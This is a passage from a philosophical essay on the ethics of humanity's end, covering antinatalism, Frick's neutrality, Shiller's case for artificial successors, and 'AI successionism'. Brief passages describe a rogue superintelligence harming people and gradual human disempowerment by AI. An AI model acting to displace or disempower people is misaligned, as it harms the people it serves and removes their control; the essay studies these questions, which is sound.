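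Another difficulty concerns the kind of future we would lose. The philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. For example, a utopia of a billion people with a wellbeing of 90 has 90 billion units, while a dystopia of a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 1 has 100 billion. On the total view, it would be worse to lose the dystopia, but most people would mind losing the utopia much more.

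### Vinding's button

Vinding adds a button that would force everyone in his world to have children, creating a vast number of happy people. In a harsher version, it would also make everyone alive suffer intensely for a significant part of their lives. He says that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, face a dilemma. If they think happy lives matter enough, they must press the button, which seems monstrous. If they refuse, they seem to admit that countless happy generations matter less than what one generation wants.

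This is a real problem for people who think we must always produce the best outcome, but not for everyone who thinks happy lives have great value. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, but that doesn't mean the five lives matter little. Similarly, someone could think that humanity's end would be a terrible loss and that nobody may force women to become pregnant to prevent it.

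Vinding could strengthen his argument by comparing his button with another. Suppose 100 trillion people already live on distant planets and will all die tomorrow unless somebody presses a button that forces everyone on Earth to have children. Many people who would refuse to press Vinding's button would press this one. If so, respect for consent can't fully explain their refusal, because both buttons override consent equally. They must also think that saving people matters more than creating them. That is evidence against the total view, although creating people could still have some value.

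### Frick's alternative

Frick bases our reason to sustain humanity on its final value, not on the number of happy lives. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Frick cites, similarly argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even if we could replace them with something slightly better. Humanity needs some births in every generation but not ever more of them, just as Finneron-Burns's forest needs new trees but not as many as possible.

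So Frick's reason would require far fewer births than the total view. Ten million people would surely be enough to sustain humanity. If about five million women had two children each, the next generation would number ten million. Those women would be only about one in 400 of the women now of childbearing age. If people were equally happy in both cases, a permanent fall from eight billion people to ten million would lose almost 99.9% of the future's value on the total view, but it might lose very little on Frick's. Beard and Kaczmarek note that Frick lets happy lives count indirectly, because losing them might reduce the final value of humanity.

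Frick also defends what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse if everything else stays the same. As Beard and Kaczmarek report, Frick thinks it fits well with the Asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones. It also helps him avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

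He borrows another argument from Broome, about road safety. Suppose a crash barrier saves a twenty-year-old woman, who then lives for another sixty years. In a stable population, saving her adds about one life to each later generation, so over ten generations it adds about 800 years of life. If we counted those years, the barrier would be about fourteen times as valuable, but in practice nobody counts them.

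Beard and Kaczmarek have a better explanation, which is that we ignore all the descendants because we know so little about how their lives will go. Someone who accepted only neutrality would still have to count the few descendants with miserable lives, but road planners ignore those too. When people know more, as with genetic screening that will spare future children a disability, they do take future lives into account.

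### Why neutrality is hard to contain

Broome himself objects that neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it swallows up things that are not neutral. Suppose that Ann exists whatever we do, while Ben exists only if we create him. There are three possible outcomes, with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

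C is better than B, because Ben gains much more than Ann loses. If adding Ben is neutral, B is not worse than A. Then C can't be worse than A either, because if it were, B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that Ann is worse off and Ben exists. If Ben's existence is neutral, Ann's loss should make C worse than A.

Frick defends neutrality against this objection. One possible defence is that A and C are hard to compare, much as a career in music may be neither better nor worse than one in law. A slightly higher salary for the lawyer doesn't settle which career is better, and perhaps a slight loss to Ann doesn't settle whether A is better than C.

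But this defence makes it harder to claim that extinction is bad. Humanity can continue only if people create billions of others. If those lives make the two outcomes hard to compare, continuing might be neither better nor worse than ending, despite the value of humanity's survival, just as Ben's life keeps Ann's loss from making the outcome worse. Frick needs to say either that humanity's value is great enough to make its survival better overall, or that this value gives us a reason to sustain humanity even when neither outcome is better.

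Beard and Kaczmarek also object that neutrality about good lives leads to what Parfit called the absurd conclusion. Suppose the next generation would contain eight billion people, and all but eight million of them would have lives worth living. If the good lives count for nothing and the bad ones still count against the outcome, this generation makes the world worse, even though 99.9% of its members have good lives. Humanity's final value would have to outweigh the bad lives in every generation. Fanciullo finds this kind of conflict in all views that add such a value.

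It is also unclear what has the final value. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that Frick seems to treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. We can usually preserve a valuable thing, such as a cathedral, without having to live as parts of it, but preserving humanity in Vinding's world would require people to live in ways they don't want. Humanity could still have final value, but sustaining it may require greater sacrifices than sustaining a cathedral.

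Clifton considers the view that humanity's survival matters because rational activity would continue. He finds that this view faces objections like those to the total view, but stronger. We seem to have reason to make existing people rational, but not to create new people who would be rational, and the same seems true of happiness. Frick can avoid a parallel objection by saying that humanity gives us reason to preserve it now that it exists, but that nobody would have had a reason to create it.

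### An ending that improves things

Some antinatalists accept the conclusion that Parfit found absurd. The philosopher Hermann Vetter started from Narveson's version of the Asymmetry, on which we have a duty not to have a miserable child but no duty to have a happy one. So by having a child you may break a duty and can't fulfil one, while you break no duty by not having one. Since nobody can be certain that a child will be happy, Vetter concluded that it is always morally preferable not to have one.

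By similar reasoning, parents should never drive a toddler to the seaside. They have no duty to take her there, but they do have a duty not to get her injured, and there might be an accident. An antinatalist would answer that the toddler misses something by staying at home, while nobody misses anything by never being conceived.

Benatar turns this answer into a general asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

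| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | bad | its absence is good |
| Pleasure | good | its absence is not bad |

Benatar thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore avoids the harm of pain, and the missing pleasure is not a loss. On this view, even a life of unbroken delight apart from a single pinprick would be worse than no life. Mogensen quotes Benatar as saying that it would be better if there were no more people. In Vinding's world, people would prevent all future human pain and, on Benatar's view, lose nothing.

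Parfit's idea of existential benefits offers a good reply. Even if the absence of pleasure is not bad, its presence is good, and an outcome with something good in it seems better in that respect than one with nothing good or bad. Benatar needs the stronger claim that absent pleasure is no worse than pleasure that somebody enjoys.

He defends this claim by comparing two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but always recovers quickly, while Healthy lacks the ability to recover quickly but never falls ill. The ability is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Quick recovery is valuable because illness is bad, but pleasure isn't always a remedy for something bad. An afternoon with friends can be good even if nothing was wrong beforehand, so the comparison doesn't work.

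Other antinatalists don't rely on Benatar's argument. Häyry and Sukenick call the asymmetry "incomprehensible" and are not convinced that every life is of poor quality. They still welcome the end of suffering. Their article *The Philosophy to End All Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2024) describes the best possible world as one in which the cycle of sentience is broken, "be that organic or otherwise". Human extinction alone would not achieve this, because wild animals would go on starving and being eaten, and no humans would be left who might learn to help them.

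Someone can hold a suffering-focused view and still think happiness is good. Suppose future people would have nine hours of happiness for every hour of equally intense suffering. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness would think it better if those people never lived, while someone who gives it five times as much would not. Vinding's ending might therefore be an improvement or a loss, depending on how good the future would be and how much extra weight suffering deserves, neither of which we can learn from the case itself.

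### Kraut's duty to keep the world peopled

If the ending is impersonally bad, somebody might have a duty to prevent it. The philosopher Richard Kraut thinks we have a general duty to populate the future with human beings for as long as the universe allows. In *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?* (2016), the bioethicist Timothy Murphy reports that Kraut bases this duty on two claims, that we owe other people beneficence (doing them good) and that the good things available in a human life are morally compelling. Kraut is arguing against both antinatalists and people who merely think we may let humanity end if everyone prefers it.

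Beneficence is an uncertain basis for such a duty. The only people we could help in Vinding's world are those already alive, and they want humanity to end. If creating people also counts as beneficence, we could do even more good by creating twice as many. Kraut would then need a way to stop his duty from growing into the one that critics find in the total view.

Murphy thinks Kraut establishes at most a prima facie duty, which other reasons can outweigh. Beneficence itself could outweigh it, and in some cases probably should. For example, if future people could only have wretched lives, it would be kinder not to create them. Murphy adds that beneficence might favour the end of humanity if we could give our descendants better lives by changing them so much that they were no longer human.

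He also denies that the good things in human life give us a reason to perpetuate them. Friendship, for instance, gives me reasons to be loyal to my friends, but perhaps no reason to make sure there are friends in a thousand years. Frick would disagree, at least about humanity as a whole, since he thinks that valuing something for its own sake includes wanting it to last. This seems true of many things we value. It would be odd to love string quartets but not care whether anyone ever played one again. But wanting something to last is very different from having a duty to make it last.

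Murphy does think it is morally desirable to work against catastrophes that humans cause and that threaten people who are already living good lives. The ending in Vinding's world doesn't cut any lives short, so this concern gives nobody there a reason to prevent it.

### Could anyone have to have a child?

Even a prima facie duty to keep the world populated would have to be weighed against the burden of carrying it out. The philosopher Christine Overall objects in First Things' *We Probably Shouldn’t Have Any Children* that a duty to continue society "would make women into procreative serfs". Beard and Kaczmarek, who think future lives may well have moral weight, note that many people don't believe anyone should ever have to have a child she doesn't want. Vinding thinks such an obligation is even less plausible when it conflicts with the preferences and moral judgements of everyone alive.

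The burden could be much smaller than pregnancy. Suppose that, before people lost interest in children, some couples freely donated embryos to a laboratory on a remote island. The laboratory has artificial wombs and machines that can bring up children well. You can press a button that will start a happy community there, which will grow to ten million people and continue humanity. Nobody has to become pregnant, pay anything or visit the island. The only drawback is that everyone else would prefer humanity to end.

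If humanity's end is a great loss, refusing to press this button is hard to justify. Other people's wishes about what happens after their deaths deserve some weight, but probably not enough to outweigh such a loss. An antinatalist would refuse because she thinks the islanders' lives would make things worse. Someone who considers pressing the button optional, even though it would inconvenience no one, should doubt that she really thinks humanity's end would be terrible.

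So impersonal value could support a duty when the burden is small, although contractualists, who don't count impersonal reasons, would deny this. It doesn't follow that anyone in Vinding's original world must have a child, because a woman there could do so only by accepting a pregnancy and perhaps twenty years of work that she strongly wants to avoid. People don't have to make sacrifices that large to save works of art, and most of us don't think they have to make them even to save strangers' lives.

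A woman in Vinding's world also couldn't save humanity by herself. If she had a baby and nobody else did, the child would eventually be alone on Earth. That would be worse for the child than growing up among other children, and the birth would delay humanity's end by only perhaps fifty years. Unless many others have children too, she has good reason not to have the baby, however much humanity's survival matters.

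### Can everyone together act wrongly?

Each person in Vinding's world can therefore excuse herself by saying that the others won't help. This excuse may seem too easy. Suppose two hikers find a man trapped under a tree trunk that they can lift only together, and neither is willing to try. Each can truthfully say that lifting alone would have achieved nothing, but the man dies because both are unwilling. It seems clear that they have acted wrongly together, and that each is also to blame for being unwilling to do her share.

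The hikers are to blame because lifting a log for ten seconds is not much to ask. If each could help only by losing a leg, we would not blame either for being unwilling, and it would be strange to say the pair had acted wrongly. The childless people in Vinding's world are more like the hikers who would lose a leg. A group that fails to prevent something bad acts wrongly only if it could have divided the burden so that nobody bore more than we can reasonably ask.

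This condition allows that a group can act wrongly even if no particular member had to do the work that was left undone. In Gheaus's example of the wells, nobody in particular has a duty to dig, but the inhabitants would act wrongly as a group if they didn't even offer better pay for digging.

In the same way, eight billion people might have a shared duty to look for the one woman in 400 who would willingly have two children with enough help. They could pay for her time and develop artificial wombs without forcing anyone to become a parent. If humanity's end is impersonally bad, they could be acting wrongly as a group by refusing to do even this, though none of the women who declined had a duty to accept. In *Future people*, Mulgan (2006) moves moral assessment from individuals to the collective, and this kind of approach makes such failures easier to recognise.

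The duty would have limits even if humanity mattered a great deal. In Vinding's world, everyone strongly prefers not to have children, and perhaps no woman would change her mind for any amount of money or help. Without artificial wombs, people could then continue humanity only by forcing someone to become pregnant. They would have no fair way to prevent humanity's end, and they would not act wrongly by letting it happen.

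## People hand the world over to artificial successors

The robots in Vinding's world feel nothing, so nobody is left when the last person dies. People could instead build machines with minds, gradually stop having children and leave the Earth to the machines. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should do this once we can.

He assumes that, perhaps by the end of this century, we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our defects. These minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and have free will in whatever sense we have it. Evolution shaped human beings to survive and not to be happy, so we grow frail, want things we can't have and are often cruel to one another, but minds we design need not be like this.

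### From global warming to replacement

Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain, even though the people who suffer for it would not exist if we had chosen differently. Shiller turns this thought into the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own lives if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. He thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make later generations much better off whenever we would have to give up fairly little, even if doing so changes which people will exist.

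Someone might accept the first principle and reject the second because lowering people's well-being seems worse than failing to raise it. Shiller replies that our choices determine who exists in the far future, so we can do little to change any particular person's well-being. We can only choose between a better-off group and a different, worse-off one. If we must not choose the worse-off group for our own convenience, it is hard to see why we may decline to choose the better-off one. He adds that most large policies help some future people and harm others. If only the harms counted, we could adopt almost none of these policies, however much good they did.

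An individualist can resist both arguments. People born in 2300 will be able to object to the heat, but no one will exist to object to never having been created. Finneron-Burns, for example, could therefore condemn the heating without accepting any reason to create a better-off group. She can also let benefits offset harms when the benefits go to people who will exist. If a new vaccine will give some future children a rash but save others from meningitis, she can weigh one against the other without supposing that anyone has a reason to create more children.

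Shiller's next step resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks we should choose an artificial child over a human one if the artificial child would have a better life, because what a child is made of doesn't matter morally. He concludes that once we can design creatures who have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

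Suppose the Earth could support either eight billion humans with a well-being of 60 each or eighty billion artificial minds with 90 each. The artificial population's total well-being would be 7,200 billion, fifteen times the human population's 480 billion. Most of the difference comes from the larger number of minds. But the Future Beneficence Principle is about how well off future generations are, so Shiller could rely on the rise in individual well-being from 60 to 90 alone.

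The principle also applies only when we would give up comparatively little. A couple who badly want a human child would give up a great deal, whereas Clare had to wait only two months and would still have had a child of her own. So the argument is strongest for people who don't much want children. But if they weren't going to have children anyway, there is no future generation for them to make better off. To show that they should build successors, Shiller would need the stronger claim that we have reason to create happy beings where there would otherwise be none.

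### A handover without force

Shiller does not think anyone should impose the change on people who don't want it. He rules out suicide and does not want to bar anyone from having children. Artificial children could replace human ones from one generation to the next, or humanity could slowly dwindle. He leaves open whether we are obliged to replace ourselves. A right to reproductive autonomy may allow us to refuse, and refusing may not be wrong. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

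These limits rule out almost every way of engineering human extinction. If 1% of people keep having large families, humanity doesn't end, and on Shiller's terms nobody may stop them. People could therefore do what his thesis describes only if practically everyone agreed.

Shiller considers three objections to replacing humanity with artificial successors. One is that our imperfections make our lives better, perhaps because an achievement means more when we might have failed. Shiller agrees that obstacles can be valuable, but doubts that humans happen to have the ideal number of them. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy solvency more. And if failure in love or a limited lifespan does improve a life, we could give artificial minds the right amount of either. That answers the objection, though a mind we deliberately made unlucky in love could reasonably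 demand a justification.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to design good minds from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need farmland and space, which he thinks we could use more efficiently to support artificial minds.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity and deserve preservation for the same reason as gorillas and blue whales. Shiller replies that designers could make artificial minds far more varied than people are. He also questions whether it is fair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He then concedes that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, and this concession matters more than he seems to think.

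If ten million people remained, they would be about 1/800 of today's population. At present levels of consumption, they would use only about 0.1% of the resources humanity uses now, leaving the rest to artificial minds. Their extinction would free very little more, so Shiller's reasons may support a much smaller human population, but they give almost no support to extinction.

Some readers will think the argument proves too much. In a footnote, Shiller considers a stronger thesis, that we should eliminate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures, and says he finds it about as plausible. He acknowledges that sceptics may treat the whole argument as evidence against its assumptions. They might deny that we can create artificial minds or could ever know we had, find some irreplaceable value in us, or hold that we owe little to future generations, which he calls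 an extreme view with few adherents. An individualist can reject the argument without taking any of these positions, because she can think that we owe a great deal to everyone who will exist and still deny that we owe it to anyone to make them exist.

### Who could complain

In this handover, nobody interferes with anyone's fertility, and people who want children can have them. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company, so even the very old might have younger friends. If merely possible people have no claims, then neither the human children who are never conceived nor the artificial minds that are never built have a complaint. An individualist therefore has no objection to a voluntary handover, but she also has no reason to want one, and the designers would wrong nobody by abandoning the project partway through.

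A living person might still object to how the handover took place. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, worries that even a benevolent ruling AI would leave little room for human self-determination. She is writing about humans who survive under such rule, but people would also live alongside machines for decades during a gradual handover. A woman of thirty could reasonably object if the machines governed her for sixty years without her agreement. People could meet this objection by leaving the world to the machines only as they died, as parents leave a house to their children.

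An artificial mind whose life matters morally has claims of its own once it exists. Its makers would wrong it by knowingly giving it a wretched life, or by destroying it when it wanted to live. Shiller assumes that we will know how to make such lives good. Without that assumption, an individualist has a strong reason to go slowly, because copying a botched design a billion times would create a billion beings with a complaint, while waiting would create none.

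People who think that things other than claims matter will judge the same handover differently. On the total view, it would be an enormous gain if the successors were numerous and happy. On Frick's view, it would destroy something of final value unless the successors counted as humanity. If Handfield is right that cultural continuity is what matters, little would be lost as long as the successors carried on our projects. If we owe it to the dead to make their sacrifices worthwhile, good artificial lives might do this as well as good human ones.

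Frick's verdict therefore depends on what counts as humanity. Sauchelli observes in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that writers on existential risk rarely define the term.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a more cautious proposal in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). As Erler (2024) explains in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, they regard human extinction as a tragedy and want artificial successors only to take over if runaway climate change or a lethal pandemic wiped out humanity.

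Erler worries first that the effort would be better spent preventing the catastrophe. The policy might also fail if the catastrophe were a rogue superintelligence, which could interfere with the successors. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it. Erler replies that if a friendly system were strong enough to protect the successors, we would expect it to be able to protect us too. He also doubts their suggestion that the rogue system might be a tolerable successor, because a machine that gave everyone cancer to find a cure quickly would be unlikely to have the qualities they hope for.

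Still, Erler accepts that it could be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, though it is harder to say what the plan would achieve. Ordinary insurance pays someone who is still alive, such as the owner of a burnt house or a dead man's widow, but this catastrophe would kill everyone who took out the insurance. They might get some comfort beforehand from knowing that their work would continue, which is the kind of benefit Scheffler and Handfield describe. Beyond that, the plan would do some good only if the successors' existence is itself valuable.

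People in the contented world don't need artificial successors as protection against a catastrophe, but they also have less to lose by building them. They have already decided against having children, so building successors takes nothing from a human future. They might do it simply because they want someone to read their books after they are gone.

### Should antinatalists wait?

Someone who wants humanity to end might have a reason to postpone it. Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, suggests that humanity may have to avoid extinction until the next kinds of intelligent being have emerged. Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure concerns minds like ours, which cannot avoid suffering. Gould thinks that very different minds may pose a challenge to that argument.

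Benatar's answer is that a blissful machine that nobody builds is deprived of nothing. Even if engineers could build a mind that was incapable of pain and so was not harmed by existing, this would show only that they may build it, not that anyone must have human children, who would suffer, so that some can become those engineers. Häyry and Sukenick would go further, since they want all sentience to end, including that of artificial minds.

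Gould's challenge is more serious for someone who thinks happiness has positive value but gives extra weight to suffering. If she counts an hour of suffering as ten times as bad as an hour of happiness is good, she might think that ordinary human lives are bad on balance, but that artificial lives with a thousand hours of happiness for every hour of suffering are very good. If creating those artificial lives required another century of human history, she might think they justified it. An individualist would disagree if the children born in that century really had lives not worth living, because they would be suffering for the sake of beings who would have missed nothing if they had never existed.

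### The dispute over AI succession

Shiller was writing about a speculative future, but by 2026 some people in the technology industry were discussing replacement as a goal, one journalists called "AI successionism". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a Vox definition of successionists as people who think artificial intelligence is our rightful heir and that we should hand over the world to it, even if we go extinct. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) reports that one successionist, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, argues that morality requires us to create a species better than our own and then get out of its way.

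On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and called it terrifying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same phrase in 2017, when he wrote that humans could either be the bootloader and fade away or merge with the machines. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

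The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people believe in replacing humanity, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Shiller's handover is acceptable to an individualist only if it is voluntary. It would not be voluntary if a few people built successors and left everybody else to make way for them, even if the successors were wonderful.

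Torres also thinks the label hides a second group, who want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Members of this group may object strongly to entirely new beings displacing us. Some people hope biological humans would live on alongside these posthumans, but Torres argues that the posthumans would have no reason to keep us.

For an individualist, the two groups offer living people very different things. A person who survives uploading may gain centuries of life, which makes uploading much like Parfit's thousand-year treatment. Erler calls such an ending "benign" because the species disappears while its members live on. If uploading only produces a copy of her, she gains nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive as software.

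### Preferring one's own kind

Many people oppose replacement because they are attached to humanity, without claiming that humans are better than anything we could build. A mother would not exchange her son for a kinder and cleverer boy, and nobody expects her to prove that her son is worth more. Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like favouritism towards one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set it aside.

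The comparison with racism needs qualifying, because a racist employer mistreats an actual applicant, whereas a couple who prefer a human child mistreat no artificial mind if none exist. However, suppose a government paid only one ethnic group to have children because it wanted the country's future to look like that group. The children who were never born could not complain, but living members of the other groups could, because the government would be treating them as inferior. A rule that the future must belong to humans might insult artificial minds in the same way, but only once they exist.

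The mother also differs from someone who is attached to humanity because her son already exists, while most of the humans whom successors would replace do not. But people often want grandchildren before they have any, and we don't think a man is prejudiced because he would rather have grandchildren than give the same resources to happier strangers. Partiality seems to give people a good reason to decline Shiller's invitation, even if they accept that the artificial lives would be better. But it doesn't give them grounds to object to the contented people, who lack the attachment and have decided for themselves.

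The economist Robin Hanson argues that people have reason to be partial towards advanced AIs. In *Who Are Your “Descendants”?*, he says that these AIs are literally our descendants, because in the general theory of Darwinian selection a descendant is a later thing that an earlier one caused to resemble it. Humans have long evolved mainly through culture, and AIs are inheriting as much of our culture as they can. Hanson also says that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

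Hanson acknowledges that, by this definition, pebbles you set rolling by kicking other pebbles are also your descendants, though he doesn't think they are very valuable ones. People don't love things because they fit the definition. A woman may love an adopted daughter who shares none of her genes and care nothing for a distant cousin. She might come to love an artificial mind too, if she had raised it or worked beside it for years, but the theory of selection doesn't imply that she should.

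Both sides also suspect each other's motives. Shiller thinks attachment to our own existence makes us resist his argument. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests that people who build dangerous technology feel torn about it, and that believing our replacement would be good relieves the tension. Ideas that make humanity look bad help, because they make its end seem less tragic. Both explanations may be true of some people, but they don't show whether replacement would be good, since a person can believe something because it is comforting and still be right.

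### If the successors are not conscious

The successors discussed so far have lives that matter morally, but Lavazza and Vilaça allow that artificial successors might have no subjective experience. Erler explains how handing the world to them could still seem attractive. On one view of personal identity, I survive as long as enough of my memories, beliefs and desires continue in a connected chain. If a machine without experience can have beliefs and desires, I might survive as that machine. And if knowledge and achievement are good for someone whether or not she feels anything, surviving in that form might be good for me.

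Erler doubts that there is much value in a world of non-conscious systems that keep getting better at science and the arts with nobody there to notice. He supports this with a good thought experiment, in which you could live for many extra years in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of what you were doing. Few people would want those years, even if they acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or wrote a great novel that neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously read.

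It is unclear how likely artificial successors are to be conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, most participants thought that computer systems capable of subjective experience are probably possible in principle. One argument for this view uses a thought experiment in which a conscious brain's parts are gradually replaced with artificial ones. But according to some theories, experience requires a biological substrate, and a theory nobody has thought of yet might also rule out digital minds. Even if digital minds are possible, a particular machine may not be conscious. *Should The Future Be Human?* notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. The essay also raises the question of whether many copies of one system would be separate individuals or something more like a hive mind, which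 affects how many lives there would be.

Someone who only wants to maximise expected happiness may not find this uncertainty very worrying. In the earlier illustration, the artificial future contained fifteen times as much well-being as the human one. If the alternative is a human future of the same length, she should prefer the handover whenever the chance that the machines are conscious is above one in fifteen, or about 7%. She would be accepting a risk of up to about 93% that nobody would be left to enjoy anything. If she instead cares only about how well off each future individual is, and treats a world without experience as worth nothing, the chance that the machines are conscious has to be above two thirds.

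She would do better to wait. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, delaying the handover by a century to learn more about consciousness would use up only a ten-thousandth of that time. Keeping the token communities would also take few resources, and it would mean some humans remained if the machines turned out not to be conscious.

For the people in the contented world the stakes are lower, because without successors they would have left nobody behind. If a person only hoped that her books would have readers, that hope goes unfulfilled, though she may never know it. On an individualist view, machines that feel nothing cannot be victims, so the ending is as permissible as it would be without them.

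People may decide not to have children because they believe that artificial minds will carry on after humanity. If a company assured them that its machines were conscious, when it had no good evidence either way, it would have misled them in one of the most important decisions of their lives. They could complain even if the machines later proved to be conscious, because the company would have been right only by luck.

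## People drift into childlessness while AI runs the economy

Shiller's handover and Vinding's peaceful ending both need people to agree that humanity should end, but it could also end without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose that by 2080 AI systems do nearly all the paid work. A 34-year-old woman lives comfortably on a state payment but can't afford a second bedroom. She enjoys her evenings with an AI friend, most of her human friends have no children, and every year she puts off deciding whether to have any, until she is too old. The man next door would rather travel than have children. If almost everyone lives like this for long enough, humanity ends, although many people may be sorry about it.

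Each person who drifts into childlessness seems to have made a private choice that wrongs nobody. Whether that is true depends on why they made it and whether together they could have arranged something better.

### Birth rates in 2026

The United Nations puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, and projects 2.23 for 2026. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the projection is too high because it misses recent falls in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. They calculate a rate of at most 2.19, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. That is just below the 2.20 they estimate is needed to replace the world's population. Their replacement rate is higher than the usual 2.1 because death rates and sex ratios vary between countries. They accept that measurement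 error could explain such a small gap. Even if they are right, world population will probably keep growing until about 2056.

South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. It has since recovered a little. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 0.80 for 2025, and a later article, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), gives 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026. Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier.

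Part of the recovery may be due to timing. When women put off having children, the annual rate drops below the number they will eventually have, then rises when the postponed births arrive. Between 2020 and 2025, the birth rate of South Korean women aged 25 to 29 fell by almost a third, while the rate of those aged 35 to 39 rose by almost a quarter. The statistics ministry also credits more marriages, more people in their thirties and friendlier attitudes to having children. Even at 0.9 children per woman, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before.

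None of these rates predicts extinction, because a birth rate describes only what people did in one period. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that humanity could be gone by 2394. They start from the number of children under five for every adult aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assume that it keeps falling by the same percentage every five years. If births per woman fell at that pace from 2.25, they would reach about 0.5 after a century and 0.1 after two centuries, when at most one woman in ten would have a child. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone gives up having children and provides no evidence that they will.

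*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) assumes instead that the world's fertility rate settles at 1.35, which leaves about 10,000 people around the year 3000. The two dates are six centuries apart because the assumptions differ. The paper's more extreme case is a worldwide rate of 0.6, supposedly South Korea's current rate, but South Korea's rate was about 0.8 in 2025 and about 0.9 by the autumn of 2026.

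Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered. In their book *After the Spike* (2025), quoted in The Dangerous Economist (2025), they deny that world population would fall to some smaller size and "hold there", though they say only that humanity could hasten its own extinction if birth rates stayed too low for a long time. The writer Samuel Miller McDonald (2025), in *There Are Many Threats to Humanity*, says that the population will "absolutely never disappear" through low fertility unless something damages our physical ability to reproduce. This is too confident, since he relies on an urge to reproduce that he calls only probably ineradicable.

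Childlessness could lead to extinction by shrinking the population until it could be destroyed by a threat that a larger one could survive, a worry Spears and Geruso raise in *With a Whimper* (2023). A plague that spared one person in a thousand would leave eight million survivors out of eight billion, but only a thousand out of a million.

### What AI might do to births

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of AI's effect on births. Much of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the component of fertility common to all countries peaked in 1978. South Korea's births rose for 27 months in a row while chatbots were spreading, but this doesn't rule out an effect, because births might have risen faster without them.

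The effect would also be hard to measure. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) say in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that epidemiologists lack a framework for measuring a population's exposure to AI. They distinguish personal exposure, when someone chooses to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, when algorithms and automated decisions affect people whatever they choose. People who spend their evenings with an AI partner may have been lonely already, so comparing them with other people wouldn't show that the AI kept them single. And if AI raised the price of land across a whole country, researchers would have no unaffected people there to compare with.

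AI might raise births. The commentator Tomas Pueyo suggests that robots and AI could help with night care, childcare and teaching, and make parenthood easier, as household machines did during the baby boom.

The imagined world of 2080 rests on a hypothesis, not on anything researchers have observed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. At present these institutions serve us fairly well, partly because they can't function without us. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can do the work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't. Governments funded by taxes on machines will have less reason to care what citizens want.

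The argument is mainly about influence, but it extends easily to births. South Korea's public pension fund may run out of money by 2071, which gives the government a strong reason to help people have more children. A government with enough income from machines would lose that reason. Parents would then have to rely on its goodwill for nurseries and schools.

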